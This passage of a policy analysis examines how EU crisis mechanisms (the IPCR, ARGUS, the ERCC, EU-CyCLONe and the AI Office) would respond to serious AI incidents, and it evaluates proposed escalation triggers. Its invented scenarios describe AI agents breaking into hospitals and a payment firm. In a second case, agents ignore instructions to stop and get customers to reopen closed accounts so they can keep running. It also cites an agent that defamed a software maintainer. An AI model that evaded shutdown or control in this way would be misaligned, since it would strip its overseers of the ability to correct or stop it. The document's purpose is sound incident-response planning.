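An AI incident can require decisions that neither the AI Office nor the cyber networks can make, such as whether governments should issue a joint public warning, share scarce medicines or confront a foreign state. EU governments coordinate such decisions through the integrated political crisis response arrangements (IPCR). The Council of the EU approved these in 2013, and their present legal basis is *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018).

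The decision defines a crisis as a situation of "such a wide-ranging impact or political significance" that it requires timely coordination at EU political level. It lists no hazards and sets no minimum number of victims or countries, and the crisis can begin inside or outside the EU. Because of the word "or", an event can qualify on political significance alone. A model's escape from its developer's control could therefore be a crisis before it harmed anyone, if governments took it seriously enough.

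### Who can activate it

The Council presidency decides whether to activate the EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), and any member state may invite it to do so. Before deciding, the presidency consults the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief and, as appropriate, the affected countries, but none of them has a veto. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of 2026, and Lithuania takes over in January 2027.

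The Council's secretariat, the Commission and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, can also activate the IPCR by agreement after consulting the presidency. They can activate it only in information-sharing mode, the lower of its two levels. The Commission therefore cannot start the IPCR alone.

The third route is the solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It obliges the EU and its members to act jointly if a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster strikes a member state. If a government invokes the clause, the presidency must immediately activate the IPCR in full mode and keep it in that mode until the invocation ends. Under a 2014 Council decision, a government should invoke the clause only if the crisis clearly overwhelms the help available to it.

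An AI incident could count as a man-made disaster under the solidarity clause, for example if an agent disabled a country's power grid for weeks. But a government that wants a meeting can invite the presidency to call one without having to show that it is overwhelmed. In the list of activations on the Council of the EU's web page *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, the presidency made every decision itself, and none followed from the solidarity clause.

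The EU's mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, is a separate instrument that covers armed aggression against a member state. Only France has used it, after the Paris attacks of 2015. Ambassadors rehearsed it in May with a hybrid attack scenario, according to Anews' *EU tests mutual defence clause in hybrid attack drill* (2026). The clause could matter if a hostile state used a model as a weapon, but an agent that escaped from a company would hardly count as armed aggression.

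### What each level provides

| Level | Who starts it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring page | The Council's secretariat, with the presidency's agreement | A web page where governments and EU bodies share existing reports |
| Information-sharing mode | The presidency, or the secretariat, the Commission and the EEAS together | New analytical reports, and round tables if the presidency wants them |
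| Full activation | The presidency, which has no choice if a country invokes the solidarity clause | Round tables that prepare proposals for EU action |

A monitoring page does not count as an activation. The presidency can move between the two modes at any time, unless the solidarity clause is in use.

The presidency chairs the round tables, which are informal crisis meetings. It chooses the participants but must invite the Commission, the EEAS and the office of the European Council's president. It can also invite affected countries, outside experts, international organisations and non-EU governments. In information-sharing mode, the participants mainly monitor events and consider whether full activation is necessary. In full mode, they draft proposals, which then go to the Council. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, oversees the process.

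The Commission and the EEAS write the shared situation reports, known as integrated situational awareness and analysis (ISAA). The reports describe the situation, the measures that governments and EU bodies have taken, and how the crisis might develop. The presidency tells the writers what ministers need to know. Much of the material comes from national crisis centres and EU agencies, which "shall endeavour" to send it in time. A member state can withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

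### What it cannot do

The IPCR coordinates decisions but gives nobody new powers over a company or a model. A round table cannot order a provider to switch off a model or hand over its logs, or make a country send experts. Any measure it proposes needs a legal basis outside the IPCR.

For example, France's presidency activated the IPCR's full mode on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 4 March the Council used a 2001 directive on temporary protection to give Ukrainian refugees the right to stay and work in the EU. The IPCR helped ministers understand the situation and prepare, but their power to act came from the directive.

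The AI Act would often be the most relevant law in an AI crisis. If ministers agreed that a model must leave the EU market, they could press the Commission to order this but not instruct it, because the Commission is independent of governments. The Commission would still have to meet the Act's conditions for such an order. Governments could also act under their own laws, for instance by disconnecting servers on their territory.

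Coordination can still put pressure on a provider, which would find it harder to ignore the same request from 27 governments on the same day than a letter from one unit in Brussels. Under the decision, a full response should also include common public messages, which would matter if people were unsure whether a widely used chatbot was safe.

### How long past activations took

| Crisis | Beginning | First use of the IPCR | Full mode |
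|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 2015 | October 2015, information sharing | November 2015 |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019, when China reported a cluster of cases | 28 January 2020, information sharing | 2 March 2020 |
| War in Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 27 February 2022 | 27 February 2022 |
| Middle East | 7 October 2023 | 16 October 2023, monitoring | 19 October 2023 |

Croatia, which took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2020, announced the first Covid-19 activation on 28 January. The Council's web page dates the activation to December 2019, under Finland's presidency. That is almost certainly a mistake, because China reported the cluster on 31 December.

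The migration crisis led to the first activation of the IPCR. In its 2018 decision, the Council credits the IPCR with monitoring the crisis, supporting the response, and reporting to ambassadors, ministers and heads of government. This is the Council's view of its own work, and it is hard to tell what ministers would have done without the IPCR. The migration activation has stayed in full mode ever since, so "full activation" can mean years of routine coordination. By contrast, Sweden's presidency ended the activation for the earthquake in Türkiye and Syria on 2 May 2023, less than three months after the disaster.

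The decision allows a presidency to act within hours, but these examples took days or weeks. The activation for Ukraine took only three days, but governments had been warned of the war for weeks and recognised it as soon as it began. An AI incident would probably be harder to recognise. OpenAI says it connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents only a week after the attack had ended, so even an activation as fast as the one for Ukraine would have come too late to stop it. The IPCR is better suited to incidents with lasting consequences, such as a damaged power grid or a stolen model in criminal hands.

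### Cyber incidents and AI in the IPCR's record

The Council's list of activations, whose latest entry dates from July 2026, includes no cyber incident and no failure of an AI model. But the 2018 decision mentions earlier exercises in which governments practised for a cyberattack.

AI comes up in only one activation of the EU's political crisis response. In April 2024, EU leaders asked institutions and national authorities to cooperate against foreign interference in the European elections, including disinformation that used AI. Six days after their meeting ended, Belgium's presidency activated the information-sharing mode. It aimed to collect all relevant information and current measures on one platform and prepare a quick joint response, according to Prompt Media's *Înaintea alegerile europene din iunie, președinția belgiană a Consiliului UE activează aranjamentele* (2024). Belgium ended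 the activation on 25 June, after the elections, but kept monitoring the situation. Poland's presidency closed the file a year later.

This is a weak precedent for AI incidents because AI was only one of the tools that foreign actors might use and no model had malfunctioned. It is still quite useful, because the presidency acted on a risk before anyone had shown that interference had changed a result. A future presidency could cite it if a provider reported a stolen or uncontrolled model that had not yet caused damage.

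The attack on the Commission in October 2026 came closer to an AI incident. Help Net Security reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI generated cyber campaign". He mentioned no contact with the Council presidency. By 19 November the Commission had contained much of the attack and restored most of the applications it had taken offline, though Regnier would not say whether the attack was over. The presidency did not convene ministers, which is reasonable for an attack on one institution with limited damage.

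The EU was practising for something similar at the time. *EU concludes major crisis drill tackling hybrid threats, NATO coordination testing* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes an exercise from 19 October to 20 November that included political debates under the IPCR on a hybrid scenario. The Commission detected the real attack on the fourth day of the exercise and confirmed it publicly the day before the exercise ended. It is unclear from public accounts whether the scenario involved AI.

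### Routes for an AI incident

The Cyber Blueprint offers the most detailed route, but only for AI incidents that also count as cybersecurity incidents. Once EU-CyCLONe has briefed the Council, the presidency decides what to do next. Even a "cyber crisis" does not activate the IPCR automatically.

The Blueprint is more specific about what happens after an activation. Reports from the two cyber networks can feed into the ISAA reports, and the presidency should consider inviting EU-CyCLONe to the round tables. A round table can also identify a gap in the response and invite a particular EU body to fill it and report back. Ministers could use this to bring in the AI Office if nobody had involved it earlier.

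**ARGUS**, the Commission's internal alert system, dates from 2005 and brings together the relevant departments and the commissioners' private offices. In a major crisis, the Commission's president can use it to convene a crisis committee.

ARGUS is probably the most natural route for a report that arrives at the AI Office. If a provider reported that its model had helped someone design a pathogen, the office could use ARGUS to alert the departments for health, home affairs and civil protection at the same time. An ARGUS alert does not activate the IPCR, but it would let the Commission form a common view before approaching the presidency or agreeing with the Council's secretariat and the EEAS on the information-sharing mode.

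**The Emergency Response Coordination Centre** (ERCC) is the Commission's round-the-clock operations centre for civil protection. It arranges help between countries, such as rescue teams and medical supplies, and serves as the IPCR's permanent contact point. Under the 2018 decision, the contact point operates only when the presidency activates the IPCR, but the Council of the EU's *How the IPCR crisis response mechanism works* also lists it under monitoring.

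The ERCC is staffed at night and at weekends, so it could fill a gap in the AI Office's cover. An AI Office official with an urgent report on a Saturday could call the ERCC and ask its staff to find the right people. The official would be improvising, because neither the AI Act nor the 2018 decision directs officials to do this. Model providers also have no instruction to report to the ERCC.

**A member state** has the simplest route. Its government can invite the presidency to act without proving anything or waiting for a network's advice, and could do so on the basis of a newspaper article. This might have been the most likely route in 2026, because governments have no right to see the reports that providers send to the AI Office and the press covered several of the incidents.

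A monitoring page is the smallest possible step. The Commission can request one, so the AI Office could propose a page on a serious AI incident through its own department. The page would add no new analysis, but governments would know where to look and whom to ask.

### The AI Office's seat

No text entitles the AI Office to take part in the IPCR. The Council's 2018 decision on the IPCR was adopted more than five years before the AI Act entered into force, and it refers to "the Commission services" without naming departments. The AI Office is part of those services, so the Commission can send it, but could also send only civil protection or cybersecurity officials.

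The office could make two contributions that other participants could not easily replace:

- In the situation reports, it could explain which model was involved, whether the model was still running, who else had access to it and what it might do next. It already prepares overviews of this kind. Its November briefing to the Advisory Forum also covered capabilities and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk.
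- At a round table, it could tell ministers what the Commission can legally require of the provider and how long that would take. Without this advice, ministers might announce a measure that nobody has the power to impose quickly.

To protect confidential information, the AI Office would do better to share a summary than a provider's full report, as with the cyber networks. Only people designated by governments and EU bodies can use the IPCR's web platform, and its contents stay there unless Coreper agrees to share them more widely. Coreper can also let countries outside the EU see the ISAA reports.

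Giving the AI Office a firm role would not require a new law. The Commission and the EEAS write the operating procedures for the ISAA reports, so they could name the office as the contributor on AI incidents. The presidency could do the same in the IPCR's procedures, with Coreper's approval.

### When the harm is biological or physical

If an AI incident makes people ill or damages machinery, the authorities that usually deal with such harm would lead the response, whatever part a model played.

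| Harm | Who would lead | Main EU mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak or release of a pathogen | National health authorities | Early Warning and Response System, Health Security Committee, the Commission's health emergency authority (HERA) |
| Poisoning or chemical release | Health and civil protection authorities | Rapid alert system for chemical incidents |
| Damage to power grids, pipelines or transport | National authorities and operators | Critical Infrastructure Blueprint, groups for electricity, gas and oil, aviation crisis cell |
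| A disaster that exceeds one country's means | The affected country | Union Civil Protection Mechanism, through the ERCC |

If a criminal used a model's instructions to release a pathogen in two countries, the health authorities would have to raise an alert within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious cross-border threat. The EU regulation on such threats covers biological, chemical and environmental dangers and those of unknown origin, so the authorities could raise the alert without knowing that AI was involved. The Health Security Committee, in which the national authorities sit, would coordinate measures, and HERA would help obtain medicines and vaccines. Europol would help the police look for the criminal.

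The IPCR could support this work without replacing it. In 2026 the presidency used the information-sharing mode for an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. On 3 July it scaled this down to a monitoring page. Since June the IPCR has also had a monitoring page for Ebola. A presidency would therefore have recent experience with an outbreak, though not with one that involved a model provider.

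The connection to the AI Office is the weak point. Under the Blueprint, if a large-scale cyber incident affects several sectors, the Commission should pass information between the cyber networks and the other crisis mechanisms and prepare a joint analysis. An outbreak that began with a chatbot's instructions involves no cyber incident, so this provision would not apply. The doctors would have no reason to contact the AI Office, and the office might not connect a provider's report about dangerous instructions to an outbreak already in the news.

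An AI incident that causes physical damage could fall under two plans at once. If an AI agent got into a power company's control system and destroyed a transformer, the Cyber Blueprint would cover the intrusion and the Critical Infrastructure Blueprint would cover the destroyed equipment. Under the Cyber Blueprint, officials should apply both plans coherently.

Loss of control fits none of these mechanisms if no one is hurt and no network is disrupted. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission lists it among the systemic risks of AI, alongside chemical and biological incidents. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that it was among the most serious security risks. Yet no sectoral body would take charge if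 a provider reported that a model was copying itself between servers but had so far done no harm. The IPCR would be one of the few places where governments could discuss such a case together.

### Should AI have its own trigger?

Several governments want more specific arrangements. In a letter that Politico published on 12 November, Finland and Estonia called for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). In October, Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which providers lose control of their models, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which draws on the same Politico article. Neither article describes a trigger in detail, such as a rule that certain provider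 reports automatically activate the IPCR.

The best reason for such a rule is that the present system depends on a presidency recognising when a technical event is significant. Leaders do not seem well prepared for that. When EU leaders arrived in Dublin on 13 November for their first in-depth discussion of AI, Latvia's prime minister said that there were much more important things, according to Antena 3's *Politico*. A senior EU official admitted that the leaders would not pretend to be experts. A trigger would put an incident on their agenda even if they did not at first understand why it was urgent.

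A presidency may also hesitate to activate the IPCR over an AI incident because doing so signals alarm to the public and to financial markets. A trigger that required activation would remove that choice, so activating the IPCR would signal less.

On the other hand, the IPCR's designers deliberately left it open to any hazard. They could not have foreseen most of the crises that later led to its activation, and a list of triggers might have excluded some of them. A fixed AI trigger would also bring the disputes over Article 55 into activation decisions. If activation depended on a "serious incident", governments could spend the first day arguing about whether damage was irreversible or whether a test was exempt. If it depended on a provider's own report, companies would have another reason to delay reporting or to describe the incident mildly.

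Diplomats have had a similar argument about sabotage and other hybrid attacks. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed an "emergency security protocol", while some diplomats preferred to rely on the IPCR rather than create new structures, according to RMF24's *Bez telefonów i asystentów*. Former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu warned that overlapping EU and NATO roles could cause chaos and delay. A separate AI crisis body alongside EU-CyCLONe and the IPCR would carry the same risk.

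The arguments against an automatic trigger are stronger, because the definition is already broad enough and a presidency can act on political significance alone. The greater danger is that the presidency would not hear about an incident in time. An instruction to the AI Office could address this, for example by requiring it to inform the presidency and the ERCC on the same day if a provider reports a stolen frontier model, a model outside its control or an incident with deaths in more than one country. The presidency would not have to act. Hungary's contact points would give each government someone who could receive the warning and understand it.

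EU leaders have not decided on any of these ideas. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* mentions no agreement in Dublin on responding to AI incidents, and the leaders plan to return to AI on 5 February 2027. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that on 1 December ministers in Brussels called for a global agreement on AI safety. Such an agreement might prevent some incidents, but it would not establish whom an official in Brussels should call when one occurs.

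## An invented incident followed from detection to the Council

The incident is invented, but the laws and deadlines are real. On Thursday 8 April 2027, AI agents use stolen passwords to break into a hospital group in Belgium, another in Croatia and a payment company in Finland. Laboratory results and appointments disappear from the hospitals' screens, and card payments fail.

The agents run on a widely used model with systemic risk. Its American developer has signed the Code of Practice and runs the model on its own servers. The model has been on the EU market for a year, so the testing exemption does not apply. On the second day, the developer suspects that its model was involved. Its logs also show that the agents had looked for weaknesses at eleven other European organisations.

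In this example, nobody establishes in the first fifteen days whether a criminal directed the agents or the agents went beyond a customer's instructions. Everyone obeys the law and reports on time, so any failure comes from gaps in the rules. The bold notes in the table mark the points where information might not be passed on.

| What happens | Who knows | What the written rules require | What depends on someone's choice |
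|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 1 (Thursday 8 April), hour 0, 08:00.** The hospitals and the payment company lose their systems. | Each victim knows only its own case. | The hospitals have 24 hours to send an early warning. The payment company has 4 hours once it classes the outage as major. | Staff decide whether to treat the outage as an attack. **Could stop:** nobody has a reason to suspect AI. |
| **Day 1, 14:00.** The payment company notifies its financial supervisor. | The Finnish supervisor | The supervisor must pass details to other competent authorities, such as the CSIRT, in good time. | The supervisor decides how quickly. **Could stop:** the case stays among financial officials. |
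| **Day 2 (Friday), 08:00.** Both hospital groups have sent early warnings. | The Belgian and Croatian CSIRTs | A CSIRT must inform other affected countries and ENISA where appropriate, particularly if an incident concerns several countries. | Each team decides what to share. **Could stop:** each team takes its case for a domestic attack. |
| **Day 2, 14:00.** The developer suspects its model, closes the accounts and finds the eleven other targets. | The developer | It must report by Wednesday 14 April, or by Sunday 11 April if the hospitals' disruption is irreversible. | It decides how sure it wants to be, and whether to warn the targets itself. **Could stop:** it waits until the last permitted day. |
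| **Day 2, 20:00.** The developer sends its initial report. | The developer, and the AI Office if an official is checking | The office does not have to acknowledge the report. | Officials decide whether to check at weekends. **Could stop:** nobody opens the report until Monday. |
| **Day 4 (Sunday), 08:00.** The hospitals have sent fuller notifications and data breach notices. The CSIRTs compare the attacker's traces. | The two CSIRTs and the data protection authorities | The notifications include a first assessment and any available traces. | The CSIRTs decide whether to compare cases and to ask about other sectors. **Could stop:** they find one attacker but do not know that one model links the cases. |
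| **Day 5 (Monday), 09:00.** An AI Office official reads the report. | The office knows the model and the other targets. The CSIRTs know the damage. | The office must protect confidential information. It has no duty to forward the report. | The official decides whether to call the cyber authorities. **Could stop:** the report stays at the AI Office. |
| **Day 6 (Tuesday).** EU-CyCLONe activates, and EU cyber bodies publish a joint warning. | National crisis authorities, ENISA and the Commission's cybersecurity officials | The CSIRTs network advises EU-CyCLONe, with no deadline. | The authorities judge whether the impact is "significant". **Could stop:** the Commission's delegate has not heard of the report. |
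| **Day 8 (Thursday 15 April).** A Croatian patient dies after doctors have to work without old test results. | The hospital and the family | On a literal count, the developer must report the death by 19 April. | Someone has to tell the developer. **Could stop:** the hospital does not know whose model was involved. |
| **Day 9 (Friday).** EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council, and Lithuania's presidency activates the IPCR in information-sharing mode. | All 27 governments | The presidency must consult the Commission first. | The presidency judges whether the attack is serious enough. **Could stop:** the briefing covers the hospitals but not the model. |
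| **Day 12 (Monday 19 April).** The AI Office formally requests the developer's logs. | The office and the developer | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. | The office decides when to ask and how long to give. **Could stop:** the answers go only into an enforcement file. |
| **Day 15 (Thursday 22 April).** The presidency holds a round table. | Governments and EU institutions | The presidency must invite the Commission. | The Commission chooses whom to send. **Could stop:** nobody present can say whether the agents might return. |

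### What the gaps would cost

The CSIRTs could know about the model and the eleven other targets by Friday evening if everyone volunteered information promptly. If nobody did, the governments could meet on day 15 without knowing about either, and nobody would have broken a binding law.

The list of targets is more urgent than the name of the model. The developer has already closed the accounts, so the CSIRTs do not need its help to stop those agents. But the agents may have stolen passwords from some of the eleven organisations, and whoever controls the agents could use the passwords later without any AI. A warning on Friday would let the organisations change their passwords before the weekend.

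The developer can recommend that warning in its report, but the recommendation will have no effect until someone reads the report on Monday. The developer could reach the organisations sooner by calling them or a CSIRT directly. RSM, a consultancy, advises companies to treat incident response as a single function, whichever authority receives the report. If the developer's lawyers deal with the AI Office and its engineers deal with the CSIRTs, neither group may notice that the list has reached only the AI Office or only the CSIRTs.

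The hospitals and the payment company report under different laws, and neither law requires them to report which AI model an attacker used. The authorities receiving these reports may never compare the cases, but the developer can see all three in its own logs.

The developer also lacks information from the hospitals. On Friday, it knows that its model took part in an attack, but only the hospitals can find out whether any records are lost for good. The developer needs this to know whether it has two days or five to report. The AI Office could put them in touch, but it would first have to find the hospitals through the CSIRTs.

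After the initial report, the Code requires no regular update until 7 May, two weeks after the round table. If the developer learned of the death, it would have to report it, but otherwise the AI Office would have to ask for any earlier update. Ministers meeting on day 15 could therefore be relying on an account of the model written on day 2.

The cyber authorities' part of the timeline is realistic. WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) describes a joint warning that ENISA, the Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre, the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe issued on 5 November, after incidents on 1 and 2 November. They took three or four days, compared with five in the example. The case helps show how quickly the networks can issue a joint warning, but not how quickly they would learn of an AI model's role.

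### The same model without a disruption

Now suppose the agents don't break into any systems. They find paid programming jobs online and persuade customers to open new accounts for them whenever the developer closes the old ones. They ignore instructions to stop. The developer can be sure of stopping them only by switching off the model for all its customers. Nobody is hurt, no service fails and the model's parameters stay where they are.

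| Step | Attack on hospitals and payments | Agents that break into nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' reports under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR | Required | Fall away, because there is no breach or outage |
| Developer's report to the AI Office | Required | Probably falls away, because there is no listed harm and no cybersecurity breach |
| CSIRTs network | Shares traces of the attack | Can at most discuss a possible threat |
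| EU-CyCLONe | Can activate for a large-scale incident | Has no incident to manage |
| AI Office's powers | Available | Available, if the office hears of the case |
| IPCR | Available | Available for an event of political significance, if the presidency hears of it |

The fixed deadlines no longer apply, and the remaining steps are all optional. If the agents had copied out the model's parameters, the Code's five-day deadline would apply again.

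The AI Office might still learn of the event through an update to the developer's safety framework or model report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that near misses may reach the office sooner through such updates than through incident reports. But the developer decides whether an event is important enough for an update, and has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't. Without an update, the office would have to hear of it from an employee's tip or a newspaper.

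### A flowchart for escalation

No EU text tells an official when an AI incident should go to other governments. Gomez and her colleagues propose a flowchart of eight criteria for this decision. It first establishes whether AI contributed to the incident and whether the incident is in scope. It then checks for three emergencies that governments should escalate at once, even without confirmed harm:

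- A model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the parameters of a model that could greatly help criminals, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- The developer has no confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

If none of these applies, the flowchart's result depends on whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether other countries must help to contain it, and whether they will suffer permanent damage. The last criterion covers near misses. The result is an escalation, an alert to share information or offer help, or no action.

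The paper justifies the immediate triggers with three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and the resulting harm. In the example without a disruption, the third trigger would apply on the day the developer realised it could not reliably stop the agents. The flowchart improves most on EU law in this case, because the AI Act would probably require no report.

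The attack on the hospitals would take longer to assess. The developer can close the accounts, so no immediate trigger applies. But the eleven other targets are in several countries, which is a good reason to escalate even if the harm so far is not severe enough. An official with the developer's logs could reach that conclusion on Friday evening, while a CSIRT without them might not realise that the flowchart was relevant.

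The paper also offers a way to handle uncertainty about irreversible damage. It uses a number, D, that runs from 0 for fully reversible damage to 1 for completely irreversible damage. The first decision uses the highest value that fits the early evidence, and officials revise it later. If the Belgian hospitals know only that their backups cover at least 90% of their records, up to 10% could be lost, so D for the records would start at 0.1. The AI Act has no such scale, so the developer would still have to decide whether losing 10% makes a disruption irreversible. If everyone starts from the worst case, the authorities will also receive more alarms that turn out to be minor.

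The proposal has other weaknesses:

- **It does not say who decides.** The authors leave institutional responsibilities to later work. They also keep the threshold values adjustable, so two governments could apply the same flowchart to the same incident and disagree.
- **The loss-of-control trigger is too broad for open models.** A developer that has released its model's parameters can never shut down the copies on other people's computers. On a literal reading, every incident involving such a model would be an emergency, however small.
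- **The tests were limited.** The authors applied their criteria to ten documented incidents after the event. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The table of results lists only one case under loss of control, an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer, and it led to an alert. The tests therefore reveal little about the trigger that matters most in the second example.
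- **The results contain inconsistencies.** The framework excludes no field of use, but the authors discarded a case about military targeting because of a military exclusion. They also give two explanations for why a case about sexual deepfakes led to escalation, first the severity of the combined harm and later its spread across borders.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* acknowledges a more basic problem, that the criteria need shared definitions and data that do not yet exist. Developers are unlikely to give an incident registry their internal logs unless a law requires it. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Gomez and Machado stress that triggers work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage.

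### Linking cases that share a model

Gomez and her colleagues also propose a way to link the incidents at the hospitals and the payment company. Under their fourth criterion, officials assess incidents together if they share a root cause and happen within a set period. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for similar ways of using AI, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. Officials would count the three attacks in the example as one incident and add up their harm.

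Financial firms in the EU already do something similar under the detailed rules for DORA, adding up related incidents with the same root cause over six months. This works because each firm can see all its own incidents. A model's developer can match incidents that involve its own model, but by the paper's own account, most other patterns would be visible only to a central body with data from many providers. No EU body currently has that role. The AI Office is the best candidate, but it does not receive the victims' reports.

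Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, want the Commission's guidance on Article 73 to cover harm that arises from several systems or several events. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to one another, without any agreement between the sellers. Their proposal would help authorities see connected failures, but the Article 73 guidance would not govern the developer's report to the AI Office.

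### Tools agreed in advance

Even if the right people knew about the incident on Friday, they would have few measures ready to use. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report by the British think tank Chatham House, recommends preparing such measures before a crisis. Its case studies suggest that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

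Chatham House recommends several tools that would matter in the two examples:

- **Draft agreements** whose main terms governments settle in calm times. The model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A full draft existed years before political support for it came together in 2016.
- **Emergency powers** that start automatically under defined conditions. They would let authorities demand data quickly, restrict a model's operation temporarily and contact other countries, under judicial control.
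- **Emergency contacts** between companies and governments, and between companies in the same supply chain.
- **Rapid-response teams** of experts from allied countries, with the international network of AI safety institutes as their most likely home. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models.
- **Shutdown mechanisms** that developers build into their systems.

On Friday afternoon, an agreed trigger such as "a developer suspects its model in an attack on hospitals in two countries" could have led to a call between the developer and the CSIRTs. A response team could also have helped work out how to stop the agents that had caused no disruption, without switching off the model for everyone.

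Chatham House concedes that governments would still need the political will to use the tools in a crisis, and that talks among many countries are too slow for an emergency. The emergency powers also fit the EU poorly because they are meant for national governments. If Belgium restricted the model under its own emergency law, the developer could argue that Belgium was interfering with the Commission's exclusive powers. An EU version would probably need new legislation.

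Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt work at hospitals that rely on it, a disruption the agents themselves had not caused. A mechanism that stops only certain agents is safer, but in the second example the developer cannot reliably stop those agents.

The forum post *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* concentrates on contact with other countries. If an incident may have a foreign connection, the post recommends that the two sides use an agreed technical channel to exchange limited evidence and test each other's explanations before any government publicly names a culprit. It also recommends that officials justify any secrecy by identifying a specific risk, and review that secrecy later. In the first example, the warning to the eleven organisations should not wait for the exchange with the other country, because they can change their passwords without knowing who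 attacked them. The channel works only if the other country has agreed to it beforehand and answers.

The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation, reports on expert discussions of how red lines and incident monitoring depend on each other. A red line defines what nobody should accept, and incident data shows whether the line is in the right place. The EU therefore has reason to begin with provisional triggers and adjust them, because officials do not yet have the data to set precise ones.

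### A duty desk and a protocol with EU-CyCLONe

A duty desk at the AI Office and a joint protocol with EU-CyCLONe would close the most obvious gaps in the table. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for either. Hungary's idea of national contact points and Finland and Estonia's request for EU-level arrangements come closest, but the published accounts do not describe how the AI Office would alert the cyber networks.

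In the first example, a duty officer could have read the report on Friday at 20:00, 61 hours before the official who opened it on Monday. But without authority to share information, the officer could not have passed the warning on. The desk would therefore need a protocol that set out in advance which reports to pass on, what to include and how quickly to send them. For an attack like this one, the officer could then send the CSIRTs the list of targets and the attacker's traces within an hour.

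Both measures would take staff time away from supervision, and most of the reports officials opened at night might prove harmless. Developers might write more guarded reports if they expected 27 national authorities to see the contents. The protocol could limit this by having officials share only what a victim needs to protect itself, but they would sometimes misjudge what that was.

A protocol with EU-CyCLONe would not help with the agents that don't break into any network. For those agents, the duty officer would need other contacts, such as the Council presidency and the ERCC, and the developer would need a reason to call.
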